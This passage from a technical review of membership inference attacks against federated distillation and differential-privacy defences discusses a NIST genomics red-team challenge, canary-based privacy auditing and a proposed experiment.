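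They proved that the leaked information grows only in proportion to the number of answers, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. On CIFAR-10, they reached 87.79% accuracy while limiting the share of correct membership guesses to at most 51.08% after one million queries. No attack could find more than about 1.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, according to a separate calculation from the same leakage total.

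They also trained a student model on 210,000 noisy labels for public images. The student reached 91.86% accuracy and can answer any number of further queries. The limit on the accuracy of membership guesses against it was 50.49%.

To use this method, a client in federated distillation would have to train models on many different selections of its records and run them all on every public input. Each model would be trained on only about half of the client's data, a serious loss for a client with 4,000 records. The guarantee covers only which records the client selected, so the predictions could still reveal the client's class mix.

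### The NIST genomics challenge

At a 2025 red-team event organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outside teams attacked federated models trained on genetic data. Gustavo de Carvalho Bertoli analysed the event in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (April 2026). The attacks targeted the clients' trained models rather than predictions shared on a public set, but the attackers saw only the models' outputs, much like a server that can choose its public inputs.

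Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker had at most 95 potentially relevant records per client and knew which records one colluding client had used. Bertoli trained seven different membership classifiers on the models' outputs. Another classifier combined their scores with the model's error on the record. In the main test, the attacker had to assign each of 73 records to the right client or to none.

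| Privacy tier | Correct assignments | Members found, combined attack | Members found, simplified LiRA | Model accuracy in a simulated federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% | 46.2% | 92.3% | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 30.8% | 0% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 0% | 0% | 16–47% |

Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time. The two columns for members found come from a separate test on the colluding client's model, at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

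The middle row shows that testing a defence against only one attack can make it look more effective than it is. Training with noise at an ε of 200 cut the share of members found by the simplified LiRA from 92.3% to zero, but the combined attack still found 30.8%.

These percentages come from just 13 members, all soybean plants, so 30.8% means four plants. The combined attack also had labelled examples from the model it was attacking, which most attackers would lack. The LiRA version was weak because Bertoli estimated its reference distribution from non-member records instead of training reference models. In the main test, the combined attack's lead over the next best one at an ε of 200 was not statistically significant.

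The result at an ε of 10 is also limited evidence of protection. Finding none of 13 members is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 20%, and the models at that level barely learned the task. In Bertoli's simulation, which used more realistic training schedules, models at this ε had accuracies between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four classes.

### How tests overstate protection

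Aerni and colleagues argue that tests of privacy defences often mislead because they average over a whole dataset. They attacked 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA's true positive rate was about 4% across all images but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The images at greatest risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

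Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so they recommend planting canaries, which are records that imitate the most exposed ones. They used 500 images with deliberately wrong labels as canaries and trained 64 models, each on a random half of them. Attack success on these canaries came close to that on the most exposed real image. Attack success on the 500 most exposed real images was only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

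Aerni and colleagues also criticise tests that use attacks unsuited to the defence. One of the five defences they studied, HAMP, replaces a model's confidences with random ones in the same order. Standard LiRA found only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. They then queried the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image, noted which ones it classified correctly, and trained a small classifier on the pattern. This attack found almost three times as many members without using any confidences. *PRIVEE*, which also keeps the order of the classes, is probably open to the same attack.

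Another defence trained a student model on synthetic images labelled by a teacher model that had been trained on the private data. It looked like the most private of the five defences when results were averaged over ordinary images, but on the canaries LiRA identified 72.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. The student never saw a private image, so it must have learned the canaries' wrong labels from the teacher's predictions. Clients in federated distillation also learn from one another's predictions, although averaging over many clients should weaken the effect.

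Finally, they criticise researchers for comparing new defences with badly tuned DP-SGD. Well-tuned DP-SGD reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and leaked a tenth as much on the canaries as HAMP, the most private of the five defences. Its ε was above 3,000, which made its formal guarantee meaningless. These models trained on almost 50,000 images, though, and a client with 4,000 could not expect the same accuracy.

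The tests of perturbed predictions fall well short of this standard. FedLP was tested only against copying, the tests of DP-FedCT give only average scores, and DP-SGD in federated distillation was tested against a single membership attack on ordinary records.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a strong membership attack on predictions that clients randomise themselves. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) comes close. Its audit of randomised response was tight on synthetic data, but the noise was added to the labels of training records, not to a trained model's predictions.

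Researchers could fill the gap by combining the canaries of Aerni and colleagues with the server's control over public inputs:

1. **Plant the canaries.** Give each of ten clients 50 mislabelled records, and include each record in the client's training data with a probability of one half. Repeat the training 64 times with new random choices.
2. **Randomise the predictions.** Have the clients send randomised labels or noisy confidence vectors, with a budget that covers the whole run. Test several totals, such as 2, 8 and 20.
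3. **Let the attacker adapt.** Allow the server to ask about each canary in every round, together with altered copies. It should know exactly how the clients randomise their answers.
4. **Score each canary.** Use clients from the other 63 runs as reference models, since about half of them will have trained on it.
5. **Compare defences at equal accuracy.** Include hard labels without noise, well-tuned DP-SGD, and an undefended model that stops training early.

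Step 1 gives about 16,000 cases in which a client did not train on its canary, so a 0.1% false positive rate means about 16 false positives, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

For randomised labels, the attacker can calculate the score directly. As before, $p$ is the chance of reporting the true label and $q$ the chance of reporting any other given label. If a share $a$ of the reference models trained on a canary answer with its wrong label, the chance that one report names that label is

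$$q + (p-q)\,a$$

The same formula applies to the reference models that did not train on the canary, with a smaller $a$. The server can then work out which group better fits the reports it received. For noisy confidences, it could start from the imitation attack by Du and colleagues, which estimates how the target would behave with and without a record. The blurring attack by Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki is less promising because it subtracts one prediction from another, which increases the noise by about 40%.

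The experiment should also run the label distribution attack on clients with very uneven classes, which the DP-SGD test by Shi and colleagues did not cover.

The comparison in step 5 would distinguish between the competing views. If randomised labels with a total privacy budget of 20 kept the attack close to random guessing, and plain hard labels did not, then light randomisation would have practical value despite its weak guarantee. If plain hard labels did just as well, the noise would be unnecessary. If DP-SGD leaked less at the same accuracy, clients that mainly want to protect single records should add the noise during training instead. A second run with 1,000 clients would test the case where the clients are phones.
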